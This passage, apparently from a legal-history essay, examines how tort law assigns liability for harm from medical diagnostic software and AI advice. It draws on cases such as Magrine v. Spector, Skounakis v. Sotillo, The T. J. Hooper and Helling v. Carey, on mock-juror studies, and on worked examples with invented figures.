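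Judge Lynch refused to hold the dentist strictly liable for the needle. New Jersey's courts had imposed strict liability on people who made a product or put it on the market, but the dentist had not made or marketed the needle, and his patients paid him for his skill. Magrine argued that the dentist could insure himself and spread the cost. Lynch replied that patients would then pay through higher fees, and that the manufacturer should bear the loss. He added that if a dentist were strictly liable for a needle, every mechanic with a faulty tool and every driver of a defective car would be strictly liable too. In *Magrine v. Spector* (1969), the Supreme Court of New Jersey affirmed the judgment, largely for Lynch's reasons.

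*Magrine* is good authority for protecting the doctor who uses a faulty program, but not for protecting the program's maker. Lynch treats the needle as a tool within a service, as Randolph Miller treated a program, and still concludes that the manufacturer should pay. A program's maker would have to argue that diagnoses differ from needles, because a doctor can often judge whether a diagnosis suits the patient, while the dentist could not have judged whether the needle was about to break.

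### If the doctor cannot inspect the reasoning

The protection that difference gives the maker depends on what the doctor can check. A doctor who disagreed with INTERNIST-1 could still press on the patient's abdomen, order another test or wait until morning, so the doctor's judgment was independent even though the program's reasoning was hidden. Other programs gave the doctor much less to check. Levy and Bell mention a computerised radiation machine that gave wrong doses because of a programming error, killing two people and seriously injuring several others. Nobody can see a dose of radiation, and by the time the patient has burns, it is too late to intervene. It would be artificial to say that the doctor's decision to treat broke the chain of causation between the error and the deaths.

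Modern programs make this problem harder. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, thought the liability of doctors and makers was especially complex where neither could explain the AI's recommendations. The maker of such a program can tell the doctor how often it fails, but cannot usefully explain when. The doctor can still check a diagnosis against the patient's signs, but cannot check a prediction of a disease that has not yet produced any.

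### If the warning is vague

A warning can shift responsibility to the doctor only if the doctor can use it. Mortimer quotes a writer who thought usable warnings were harder to write for software than for drugs, because drug makers can usually specify side effects, while warnings of unknown programming errors "must be left somewhat vague and uncertain". Another lawyer she quotes insisted that a warning had to explain safe and proper use, not just mention that something might go wrong. Mortimer added that an inadequate warning might itself make an expert system defective.

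Makers of diagnostic programs could not list errors that nobody had found, but they could often give useful warnings because they knew which diseases their programs covered and how the programs had performed in tests. The Leeds group could have given a buyer its program's short list of diagnoses and warned that the program was less accurate in other hospitals. A doctor could have acted on that information. An instruction to "always use clinical judgment" would have given the doctor no useful information, and a court would have had good reason to give it little weight.

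COMET, a program published by the British Medical Association to advise on consent to treatment, carried disclaimers. According to Mortimer, its opening screen had a notice that the user was ultimately responsible for decisions, and each session ended with a note that the user might well disagree and should discuss the case with teachers or colleagues. She thought the need for a doctor's judgment "arguably breaks the chain of causation" for strict liability. But she added that if medical staff came to rely on COMET as a standard tool, its maker might be liable for a manufacturing defect, like the maker of a faulty scalpel.

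The two halves of that opinion are hard to combine. However popular COMET became, its disclaimer would stay the same and staff would still have to exercise judgment on its advice. Only the amount of checking they actually did would change. Mortimer also wanted makers to be strictly liable for manufacturing defects in mass-produced programs for doctors, but they never would be if the mere presence of a doctor broke the chain of causation. Her position makes sense only if courts look at what the doctor actually did with the advice.

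### If nobody reviews the output

The maker has neither defence without an intermediary. Mortimer expected companies to sell diagnostic programs for home use, and thought strict liability should apply to them because the buyer would have only the program to rely on. She imagined a program that recommended an antihistamine without asking about asthma. Frank reached a similar conclusion about factories, where any computer assistance "not filtered through independent human oversight" could link the program to an injury from a badly made product. Frank expected liability to follow as computers took over more of the work.

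Corpsmen on US Navy submarines would have been a harder case, since they would have read the program's advice without being able to judge it. On Richards and Walter's reasoning, a court should consider a product's actual users, who in this case would have been corpsmen rather than physicians.

Later writers have kept the distinction. Brookings' *When medical robots fail* uses the difference between automation that substitutes for a professional and automation that complements one to decide what vendors should be liable for. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* connects the intermediary doctrines with the 21st Century Cures Act's exemption for software whose advice professionals can review, arguing that both rest on the assumption that technology is safer with a human monitoring it. It also describes the intermediary doctrines as breaking the chain of causation, but this confuses the two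 defences. The Cures Act governs what a maker must do before selling software, so an exemption under it does not determine whether the maker is liable to an injured patient.

### *Skounakis v. Sotillo*

Courts have decided few such cases since, and Stanford HAI (2024) still described the case law on AI-related liability in healthcare as sparse. One of the closest is *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), decided by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division. The program in that case recommended treatment and did not make a diagnosis, but the case still tests the 1980s arguments about makers' liability.

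Michelle Skounakis had been losing weight under the care of Melissa Sotillo, a gynaecologist who followed a computer program designed by Dr. G's Franchising Companies. After almost six months her weight loss stalled. She had already been prescribed phendimetrazine, a weight-loss drug, and Sotillo added Cytomel, a thyroid hormone. Skounakis died of a blocked coronary artery within fifteen days. Her husband sued the doctor, her practice and the company.

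The husband's main expert was Bruce Decter, an internist and cardiologist. Decter thought Sotillo should have taken a full history, should not have given these drugs to a patient whose body mass index was below 30, and should have known that Cytomel carried a prominent warning about its use for weight loss. He also thought the company fell below the standard of care by including the two drugs together in its program, since their combined effects were well known. The trial court excluded his evidence, partly because he was not an expert in software, and then dismissed the case because the husband had no other expert to support it.

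The Appellate Division reversed both decisions and sent the case back for trial. Decter criticised the program for endorsing a dangerous combination of drugs, and a practising doctor could assess that without knowing anything about its code. The judges also accepted his explanation that the company had caused the death because its program recommended the drugs and Sotillo prescribed them accordingly.

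If other courts took the same approach, patients could prove that a program gave bad medical advice without finding the line of code responsible, which would spare them much of the burden that Mortimer feared. But the opinion was unpublished and binds only the parties. The court decided that a jury could hear Decter, and made no finding that the program was defective or the company negligent.

In *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, Weiss (2018) listed questions about the company that the court had left open, including whether a medical standard of care applies to software at all. A doctor can testify that a combination of drugs was wrong for a patient, but how accurate a program should be is less obviously a medical question. That question would be even harder to answer for a diagnostic program, because even a good one will sometimes miss appendicitis, whereas a dangerous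 combination of drugs is wrong for almost everyone.

Weiss also asked what a patient must prove about causation when the software advises only the doctor. Both drugs required a prescription, and Weiss presumed that courts would hold Sotillo to her own duty to exercise medical judgment, whatever the program recommended. That would make her liable, but the company could be liable too, since two parties can both cause a death. By letting Decter blame the company, the court at least did not treat Sotillo's prescription as automatically breaking the chain of causation. But the court never discussed superseding cause in its opinion, so it cannot be said to have rejected Frank's argument.

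Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, which New Jersey applies to drugs, a drug maker can warn the doctor in place of the patient. Cytomel's maker had warned doctors on the label and would have been protected. Weiss wondered whether the software company could claim the same protection if its program had displayed an instruction for Sotillo to read the labels of the drugs it recommended. The software company's argument is weaker because its program allegedly recommended the combination that the label warned against.

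## Was a doctor negligent for overriding a correct computer diagnosis?

Michelle Skounakis's husband sued a doctor who had done what a program recommended. A patient could also sue a doctor who had rejected a program's correct diagnosis. Under the malpractice law of the 1980s, the doctor was not negligent merely because the program proved right. A doctor's diagnosis had only to be reasonable, as Frank noted, and a careful doctor can have good reasons for an opinion that turns out to be wrong. The patient had to show that a careful doctor with the same findings and printout would have acted differently.

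### What made an override careless

In 1989, Mortimer suggested that courts could conceivably hold physicians liable for not relying on the advice of expert systems, because the systems might be more reliable than human judgment. She cited no case, and her reason does not fit her own example, INTERNIST, which by her figures had made fewer correct diagnoses than the treating physicians. But she had in mind using the program as a checklist, to make sure the doctor had not overlooked a possible diagnosis. A program less accurate than the doctor can still be valuable for that, because the doctor only has to consider the diagnoses it suggests.

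Later in the same article, Mortimer went further, using the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under it, courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from an accident itself, if such accidents seldom happen without negligence. She argued that if an expert system turned out to have no defect, "the only reasonable conclusion" was that the physician's judgment had been negligent. Applied to overrides, this would make a doctor liable whenever a sound program was right and the doctor wrong, even if the mistake was reasonable. Mortimer doubted that the doctrine would work against a program's maker, because computer errors often occur without negligence, but that reason applies to wrong diagnoses too.

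Suppose the program puts appendicitis at the top of the young woman's list, the doctor sends her home anyway, and her appendix bursts that night. Her lawyer would ask why, and the doctor might answer that her tenderness was slight and the program had given it too much weight. In the invented figures used earlier, the tenderness raised the odds of appendicitis against harmless pain from 1:2 to 2:1. Even if the doctor was right to ignore it completely, the odds only fall back to 1:2. If those were the only two possible diagnoses, one such patient in three would have appendicitis. Distrusting the program is a reason to disregard its answer, but it isn't evidence that the pain is harmless. The doctor would need evidence against appendicitis, such as a record of several identical attacks that had each passed by the next morning.

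A doctor with a good reason for overriding the program could still be careless about checking that reason, since examining the patient again a few hours later would have taken little effort. Courts informally weigh such burdens and benefits when they decide whether a physician was "reasonable and prudent", according to *The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law*. The disagreement with the program strengthens the case for a second examination, because an easy test that could settle the matter is worth more when two imperfect opinions conflict than when they agree.

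A doctor still did not have to test for everything on a printout. At most 37% of the diagnoses suggested by the commercial programs that Berner and colleagues tested were relevant, so a doctor who investigated all of them would have put patients through many pointless tests. How much checking was reasonable depended on how dangerous the disease was, whether early treatment would help, and how expensive or risky the test was. All of these factors clearly favored checking for appendicitis.

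The patient would have her best case against a doctor who never considered appendicitis. A doctor who glances at the printout and files it has not really weighed the advice and rejected it. Experts might testify that some careful doctors would have judged her pain harmless, but that is a weaker defence for a doctor who never judged whether she had appendicitis.

If American experts agreed that careful doctors would have kept her in hospital on those findings, she could win without the printout. If they disagreed, the printout might have been decisive, but in 1985 they could not have testified that doctors customarily followed such advice. The doctor was safer still in England, where Lord Scarman said in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984) that a judge could not find negligence merely by preferring one respectable body of professional opinion to another. A judge probably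 could not have done so by preferring a computer's opinion either.

She would also have to prove causation. If her appendix burst an hour after she left, surgeons might not have operated in time even if the doctor had accepted the program's diagnosis at once.

### Accuracy over a hundred patients

A patient's lawyer would want to tell the jury that the program was better at diagnosis than the doctor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that both diagnose the same 100 patients.

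| Who was right | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both the doctor and the program | 60 |
| Only the program | 15 |
| Only the doctor | 10 |
| Neither | 15 |

The program diagnoses 75 patients correctly and the doctor 70. In the 25 cases where exactly one of them is right, the program is right in 15, or 60%. If doctors always deferred to the program, a hospital would get five more correct diagnoses per hundred patients than if they always followed their own opinion.

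But a doctor who disagrees with the program cannot assume that one of them is right, because both may be wrong in different ways. If that happened in 5 of the 15 cases where neither was right, there would be 30 disagreements, and the program would be right in half of them and the doctor in a third. So a program can be more accurate than a doctor overall and still be wrong in half of their disagreements.

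The 60% is also an average over patients who differ in ways the doctor may be able to see. Suppose that in 10 of the 25 cases the doctor knew something that the form had no box for, such as that the patient was taking steroids, and was right in 8 of them. In the other 15 cases the doctor had only a general impression and was right in 2, while the program was right in 13. A doctor who overrode the program only when they had such specific knowledge would diagnose 60 + 8 + 13 = 81 patients correctly, more than under either of the hospital's rules. Judging every override by the overall 60% would be unfair to a doctor who had a specific reason and far too generous to one who had none. The lawyer's question about the doctor's reasons therefore matters more than the program's average score.

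Trials give a distorted picture of overrides because patients who benefit from one have no reason to sue. If the doctor overrides the program in all 25 cases where they disagree, 10 patients are better off and only the other 15 might sue. The program was right about all 15, so a jury that heard all their cases would think it infallible, though it was wrong about 25 of the hundred patients.

If the hospital had ordered doctors to defer to the program, its lawsuits would give the opposite impression. Patients could sue over the 10 cases in which the doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis for the program's wrong one, and jurors would wonder why anybody trusted the machine. Neither set of lawsuits shows which policy is better. To find out, someone would have to record the doctor's diagnosis and the program's for every patient, including those who recovered.

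### The printout as evidence

A jury would hear the program's advice only if the judge allowed it, and the main obstacle was the rule against hearsay. Frank traced the rule to Sir Walter Raleigh's 1603 trial for treason, where the main evidence was a sworn statement and a letter from an alleged fellow plotter, Lord Cobham. Raleigh insisted that Cobham had retracted the accusation and asked to question him, but the prosecutor refused to produce him. The court convicted Raleigh, and continued outrage over the trial eventually led to the hearsay rule. The rule later kept out printouts because a computer could not be cross-examined either.

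The hearsay rule gave little protection to a doctor who had overridden a correct computer diagnosis. The young woman would not need the printout to prove that she had appendicitis, because the surgeon who removed her appendix could testify to that. She would need it only to show that the doctor had seen appendicitis at the top of a list and sent her home. She could probably use it for that, just as a doctor could use a printout to explain a decision. Courts also made an exception for routine business records, so the printout might be admissible on that ground if the hospital routinely filed every one.

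A doctor who had followed a computer's wrong diagnosis still could not offer the printout in court as expert opinion that the patient's pain was probably harmless. Averill (1984), in *Computers in the Courtroom*, proposed that courts admit a computer's diagnosis as expert opinion when a physician had used the computer and the patient came to harm. Averill thought that courts might require doctors to consult diagnostic computers once the machines were ready for clinical use, and that the proposed rule would encourage doctors to do so.

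Patients could still challenge the printout by calling human experts to contradict it or presenting evidence that the program was unreliable. The jury would decide how much weight to give the printout, considering how accurate such programs were at the time. Averill thought the jury's freedom to discount the diagnosis would stop doctors from relying too heavily on computers as a defence.

The proposal would also have affected overrides, because a rule that admits the program's opinion when the doctor followed it presumably also admits it when the doctor did not. A patient who could find no doctor willing to testify against a colleague could then use the opinion of the hospital's own computer as expert evidence. Averill wanted to encourage doctors to consult programs, but the rule would also have given doctors who consulted one a new reason to agree with it.

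How well this safeguard works depends on what the jury knows about the program. Frank listed what lawyers usually cross-examine human experts about, which is their qualifications, the facts and premises they assumed, the soundness of their conclusions, and possible bias. Some of this would work quite well with a program. Published tests could stand in for qualifications. A lawyer could also change one finding and run the program again, which would give a more exact answer than all but a few human experts could. In the young woman's case, recording her tenderness as absent would change the odds from 2:1 to 1:8.

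Bias would be much harder to expose. Frank observed that experts' personal biases pass into a program along with their knowledge. Programmers unintentionally add other biases, for example when they decide which of two conflicting rules should prevail. The experts who built the program could explain this in court, but Frank thought such support would make the computer "a most ungainly witness". Somebody would also have to vouch for the truth of its output, since a machine cannot take an oath or go to prison for perjury.

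Frank nevertheless expected judges to relax these rules as people came to regard computers as authorities. Averill's safeguard would then be most likely to fail, because jurors who shared that view might give a printout more weight than its accuracy justified.

### How mock jurors judged overrides

Averill and Frank could only guess how jurors would react. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each participant read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient, so the AI's advice had been right whenever the physician rejected it. Participants rated from 1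 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The table sorts the average ratings by the dose the patient received, which separates the effect of going against the AI from that of giving unusual treatment.

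| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

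In the first experiment, rejecting the AI's advice lowered the physician's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the patient received, and giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by 0.68. Physicians who rejected standard advice were rated 1.14 standard deviations below those who accepted it. This large gap combines the two effects, because a physician who rejected standard advice also gave nonstandard treatment. When the patient received the standard dose, the gap between accepting and rejecting the advice was 0.76 standard deviations. These participants therefore thought less of a physician for giving ordinary treatment if a computer had advised something else. That would have surprised most lawyers of the 1980s, who expected custom to protect the doctor.

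The penalty for rejecting the advice was much smaller in the later American sample, at 0.42 points for either dose. Attitudes to AI may have changed between 2020 and 2023, or the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways. The German physicians' views matter because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. The physicians were more lenient overall. They marked down a colleague who rejected the AI's advice and gave the nonstandard dose, but only slightly marked down one who rejected it and gave the standard dose, and the second difference could have been due to chance.

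Both experiments have limits as evidence about trials. About a third of those who completed the first one failed comprehension checks and were excluded, leaving 1,356 for the analysis, although including everyone gave similar results. Participants did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors. Even the lowest American average was close to the middle of the scale, so these ratings do not show that a jury would have found against the physician. Every participant read about a physician who had AI advice, so the experiments do not show how they would have judged the same mistake without it.

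Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by the university's researchers in which more than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over bleeding in the brain and the other over an abnormality in the chest. In every version of the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleeding. When the story did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. Half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

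Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. Where the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleeding, this information reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that people who knew AI made mistakes were also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. In the hundred-patient example, a jury that sees only failed overrides cannot tell how often the program errs. An error rate would give the jury part of the information it lacks, so Averill's safeguard would work better if lawyers had to present one.

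The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working made a difference. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overrode a correct AI alert for bleeding in the brain. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions of the case. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the alert, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist read the scan first without AI and then again with the alert, 52.9% did.

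Participants may have taken the first reading as proof that the radiologist had thought independently. The radiologist who read the scan before seeing the alert also read it twice, so the experiment cannot show whether the second reading mattered or only the order. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses something. Still, the result suggests that a doctor who overrides a program will be easier to defend if they reached and recorded their own diagnosis before looking at the program's.

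### Did liability push doctors to defer?

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, thinks the incentives now favour agreeing with AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird said that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". Patients then face anxiety and follow-up tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

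But as Tobia and colleagues pointed out, a doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit also depends on whether the patient is harmed. A doctor who is confident that the advice is wrong makes harm more likely by following it. In the hundred-patient example, a doctor who knew about the steroids and deferred anyway would be wrong in 8 cases out of 10. Jurors' attitudes give doctors the most reason to defer when they have no strong opinion, and in those cases deferring may well be best for the patient too.

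Doctors also fear being sued for accepting AI advice too readily. In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians worried that colleagues would accept the advice without thinking critically, which could be malpractice. One was concerned that a record of accepting or rejecting the advice might affect liability. Physicians interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wanted AI tools to show how their advice fitted the hospital's guidelines, because following those guidelines offers some legal protection. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore push doctors toward whatever their hospital has approved, whether or not it matches the program's advice.

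Few radiologists say they defer to a computer. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a system that looks for bleeding in the brain, the same task as in the mock trials. Only two trusted the system when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Their stated trust is weak evidence of what they do, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers in the mammogram experiments. But jurors would need to hear the complaint about false alarms, because a single ignored alert looks much worse to someone who does not know how many earlier alerts were false.

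No comparable evidence exists for the 1980s, when very few doctors had a program to defer to. A doctor who worried that a printout in the file could be used as evidence of negligence could also avoid the problem by not consulting the program. Mortimer quoted a similar concern that imposing strict liability on doctors might discourage them from using expert systems to double-check their diagnoses. Liability for overrides could have had the same effect, unless the courts also held doctors liable for not consulting the program.

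## When had courts required a precaution that a profession did not use?

Almost no doctors consulted diagnostic programs in the 1980s, and in most states following common practice was close to a complete defence against a negligence claim. To overcome that defence, a patient's lawyer needed examples of courts that had found a whole trade or profession careless. Writers on computers and malpractice relied on three decisions: a 1932 case about lost barges, a 1974 case about an eye test, and a 1983 case about doctors who had not looked up the dangers of a drug.

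### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. According to *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a decision by the federal Second Circuit appeals court, the weather was fair when they passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on March 8. Before noon the next day they were in a gale off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both barges sank.

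The morning forecast broadcast from Arlington predicted increasing winds, and the evening forecast raised this to "fresh to strong". Four other tows took shelter behind the breakwater that afternoon, and at least three of their masters had received the morning forecast or a similar one. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had radios on board, but neither radio worked. The tugs' owner had neither supplied the sets nor checked them. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for economics students, Whitney reprints the part of the opinion in which Judge Learned Hand called the sets private property and "partly a toy".

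Hand held the tugs liable. He accepted that what most people in a trade do is usually prudent, but said a whole trade might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts therefore had to decide what care was required, and some precautions were "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A good radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it protected the barges greatly.

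Those sentences made the case famous, but Hand did not need them to decide it. He also wrote that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. Where some owners had thought a device necessary, he reasoned, a court could at least say that they were right "and the others too slack". Because he was choosing between two existing practices, a later court could treat his remarks about universal disregard as an aside.

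Scholars have since disputed even his account of the facts. The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner reviewed the record of the case, as did Richard Epstein. According to *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016), they found that at least 90% of tugs on the East Coast carried radios at the time. If so, the owner had fallen below the custom of the trade, and the case is a poor example of a court requiring more than custom did.

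Hand and his critics may both be right, because he was counting the lines that supplied radios and they were counting the tugs that carried them. Hand wrote that only one line equipped its tugs with radios, while the others relied on their crews to bring them. The 90% figure includes tugs where a crewman brought his own radio, so it does not show that owners usually provided one. On that reading, the trade already knew that radios were useful, but most owners had failed to make anyone responsible for keeping them in order.

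Landes and Posner also objected in principle, arguing that if a safety device costs much less than it saves, customers will pay for it and it will already be customary. As a judge in 1993, Posner limited this argument to cases in which the likely victims are the trade's customers, as the barge and cargo owners were.

Hemel replies that owners may not know whether a device is worth its price, and that no single owner has enough reason to find out. In his invented figures, a radio costs 7 and will save an owner either 9 or 1 in expected losses, with an even chance of each. The average saving is 5, so nobody buys one. A study to find out which saving is correct would cost 2. It would have an even chance of showing that a radio was worth buying, in which case an owner would gain 9 − 7 = 2, so the study is worth only 1 to a single owner. It would be worth 100 in total to the owners of a hundred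 tugs, but an owner who paid for it could not stop the others from using the result. A lawsuit gives both sides a reason to gather the evidence, and the judgment makes it public.

Posner's argument is weaker still in medicine, because few patients know enough to shop for a doctor who gives a particular test.

### A test for glaucoma

Barbara Helling first consulted two Washington eye specialists, Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin, in 1959 for nearsightedness, and they fitted her with contact lenses. From 1963 she returned many times with eye trouble, which they blamed on the lenses. In October 1968 Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which fluid drains poorly from the eye and the rising pressure damages the optic nerve. Helling was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at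 least ten years.

Experts for both sides testified that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. Carey explained that glaucoma affected at most about one in 25,000 people under 40, compared with two or three in a hundred over 40. The profession expected a test if a younger patient's symptoms suggested the disease, but Carey testified that Helling had first complained about her field of vision only a month before the diagnosis. The jury found for the doctors, and the Court of Appeals upheld the verdict.

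The Washington Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Justice Hunter quoted Hand's passage about lagging trades and held that reasonable prudence had required the test, regardless of the profession's standards. The test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and Hunter saw "no judgment factor involved" in giving it.

Helling had complained that the trial judge gave the jury the wrong instructions. Hunter went much further and declared the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving a new jury to decide only the damages. The doctors had followed the undisputed custom of their profession. Hand had said that a court could find negligence in such a case, but he had not had to do so himself, because some tug owners did provide radios.

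Hunter's treatment of the odds is the weak part of the opinion. He wrote that the one patient in 25,000 was "entitled to the same protection" as patients over 40. That is a reason to take her loss seriously, but it does not account for the other 24,999 patients doctors would have to test to find her.

Justice Utter, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the doctors should pay but was uneasy about calling them negligent. It seemed illogical to Utter for judges without medical training to call specialists careless when they had taken all their profession's usual precautions. In Utter's view, the court was choosing whether a loss should fall on an innocent patient or on a doctor who had acted reasonably but could have prevented it, which came close to strict liability. Utter would have imposed strict liability only where a well-known, harmless test gives definitive results, early treatment works,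 and the disease does irreversible damage if it goes undetected for long enough.

### Hand's formula

Hand had meanwhile proposed a way to decide which precautions the law requires. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke away from its moorings, he wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

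B < P × L

In that case the burden was the cost of keeping someone on board to watch the barge. Feldman and Kim (2002), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, write that economists and lawyers treat the opinion as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to decide negligence. Lawyers had weighed risks informally long before that. *The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law* describes an 1871 suit over a man killed by a train as he threw a child to safety. A 1915 commentary on the suit compared the danger to the man with the value of the child's life and the chance of saving it, without using numbers.

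According to testimony in *Helling*, one in 25,000 patients under 40 has glaucoma, so P is 1/25,000. Suppose a pressure test cost $5, a price invented for this example. Testing 25,000 patients to find one case would then cost $125,000. Under the formula, the doctors should have given the test if L, the harm to a young woman of losing most of her sight, was more than $125,000.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of this table after the first changes one of them. The figures are again invented, except for the risks.

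| Assumption | Cost for each patient whose sight is saved |
|---|---|
| One $5 test, risk of 1 in 25,000, and treatment always works | $125,000 |
| The test costs $20 | $500,000 |
| Each patient needs four tests between the ages of 20 and 40 | $500,000 |
| Testing and treatment save the sight of only half of those with the disease | $250,000 |
| 5% of healthy patients have a high reading and need further tests costing $50 | $187,500 |
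| The patients are over 40, with a risk of 1 in 50 | $250 |

The third row is included because one test at 20 cannot detect a disease that begins at 30. Utter noted that pressure usually has to stay high for five to ten years before it permanently damages the nerve, so a test every five years might be enough. Utter also acknowledged that other tests are needed to confirm a high reading, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the results are definitive. If a $20 test must be given four times and saves only half of the patients with glaucoma, each success costs $4 million, and the doctors' custom looks sensible.

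The last row suggests why eye doctors tested patients from age 40 onwards. Finding a case at that age costs about one five-hundredth as much as it does among younger patients. The profession had apparently already weighed costs against benefits, although it could have undervalued younger patients' sight.

*The Decision-Analytic Approach* says the *Helling* court took a mathematical approach, but neither Hunter nor Utter did the multiplication in Hand's formula or mentioned *Carroll Towing*. Schwartz and Komesar later did the calculation and found that the decision agreed with the formula, given how they had set out the choices.

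Hand did not rely on the formula to produce a figure. He wrote that, of the three quantities, only care could ever be estimated in numbers, and often even that could not. Statistics on the probability of an accident were never available, he said, and injuries varied too much to measure. He thought such equations useful, if at all, for directing attention to the factor that might decide the case. For glaucoma in young people, that factor is its rarity, which the *Helling* majority treated as almost irrelevant.

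### What became of *Helling* in Washington

Washington's legislature reacted within about a year. A 1975 House bill would have judged doctors by the skill and care "practiced" by others in the same profession, making custom the test again. Before passing it, legislators changed the standard to the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others.

The change of word decided *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) in the Washington Supreme Court. Elisabeth Gates was 54 when she went to an eye clinic in 1972 with blurring and gaps in her vision. She was severely nearsighted, which doubled her risk of glaucoma, and the pressure in her eyes was borderline. Her doctor looked at her optic nerves, saw nothing wrong and told her he had checked for glaucoma and found everything all right. He had not dilated her pupils or tested her field of vision, though both were cheap and free of risk. She came back twelve times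 over two years before the clinic diagnosed glaucoma. By then her vision with glasses had fallen from near 20/20 to 20/200.

There was evidence that the doctor had done what his profession expected, but seven of the nine justices held that the jury should have heard about the *Helling* rule. They reasoned that other eye doctors had the skill to give the two tests, whether or not they customarily gave them, so the statute left room for a higher standard. They also held that the doctor had a duty to tell Gates about her high eye pressure and the further tests, so that she could decide whether to have them.

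Justice Dolliver objected that the majority had frustrated the legislature's purpose. He quoted a committee report that named *Helling* as the reason for the bill. According to the report, the bill "as introduced" would restore the old standard, but the report described the substitute bill in the new words and did not repeat that claim. The report supports Dolliver on why legislators began the bill, but is less clear about what they thought they had passed.

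*Gates* imposed a lighter duty on doctors than *Helling* had. Gates had symptoms, a borderline pressure reading and a known risk, and the court let a jury decide whether prudence required more tests. Her case also casts doubt on Hunter's confidence in the pressure test. A second reading, taken soon after the first, was in the high range of normal. There was also evidence that pressure in early glaucoma can swing between normal and abnormal within a day, so a single test might have missed Barbara Helling's disease.

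Washington's legislature had passed a second malpractice statute in 1975, which required the care expected of a "reasonably prudent health care provider" in the defendant's profession. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Harris v. Groth* (1983), Justice Utter wrote that the statute had made reasonable prudence itself the standard. The court explained in *Watson v. Hockett* (1986) that doctors' actual practice is still relevant evidence, but no longer necessarily settles whether a doctor's care was reasonably prudent.

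*The Decision-Analytic Approach* reported in 1984 that Washington's legislature had restored the profession's own standard, but the state's judges had by then twice held that it had not. A lawyer who relied on such summaries would have thought that *Helling* was no longer the law in Washington, although its central idea still was.

### The drug nobody looked up

The third case seems the most useful for an argument about information, but the court did not overrule a custom. Jean Harbeson took Dilantin to control her epileptic seizures. Between November 1972 and July 1973, she and her husband told three doctors at an Army hospital near Tacoma that they were thinking of having more children, and asked about the drug's risks. Each doctor mentioned cleft palate and temporary excess hair. None of them searched the medical literature or consulted any other source. The Harbesons, who already had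 a healthy son, then had two daughters, both with growth and developmental problems that the trial judge attributed to Dilantin.

The Washington Supreme Court's *Harbeson v. Parke-Davis, Inc* (1983) is mainly about whether parents and children can sue over such births. The case began in federal court, where the trial judge made findings on the doctors' conduct and then asked the state's justices whether such suits were allowed. On those findings, the doctors were negligent because they failed to look for information. That failure was also a cause of the births, because an adequate search would have revealed the risks and the Harbesons would then have had no more children.

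The doctors' failure to search the literature mattered a great deal, but the justices did not decide that doctors must do so. They accepted the trial judge's conclusion that these doctors had fallen below the standard of the average physician, without discussing the evidence for it. That conclusion was also narrower than a general duty to search. The doctors had failed to do a literature search "or to consult other sources" after a patient asked all three a specific question, so a telephone call to a better-informed colleague might have been enough.

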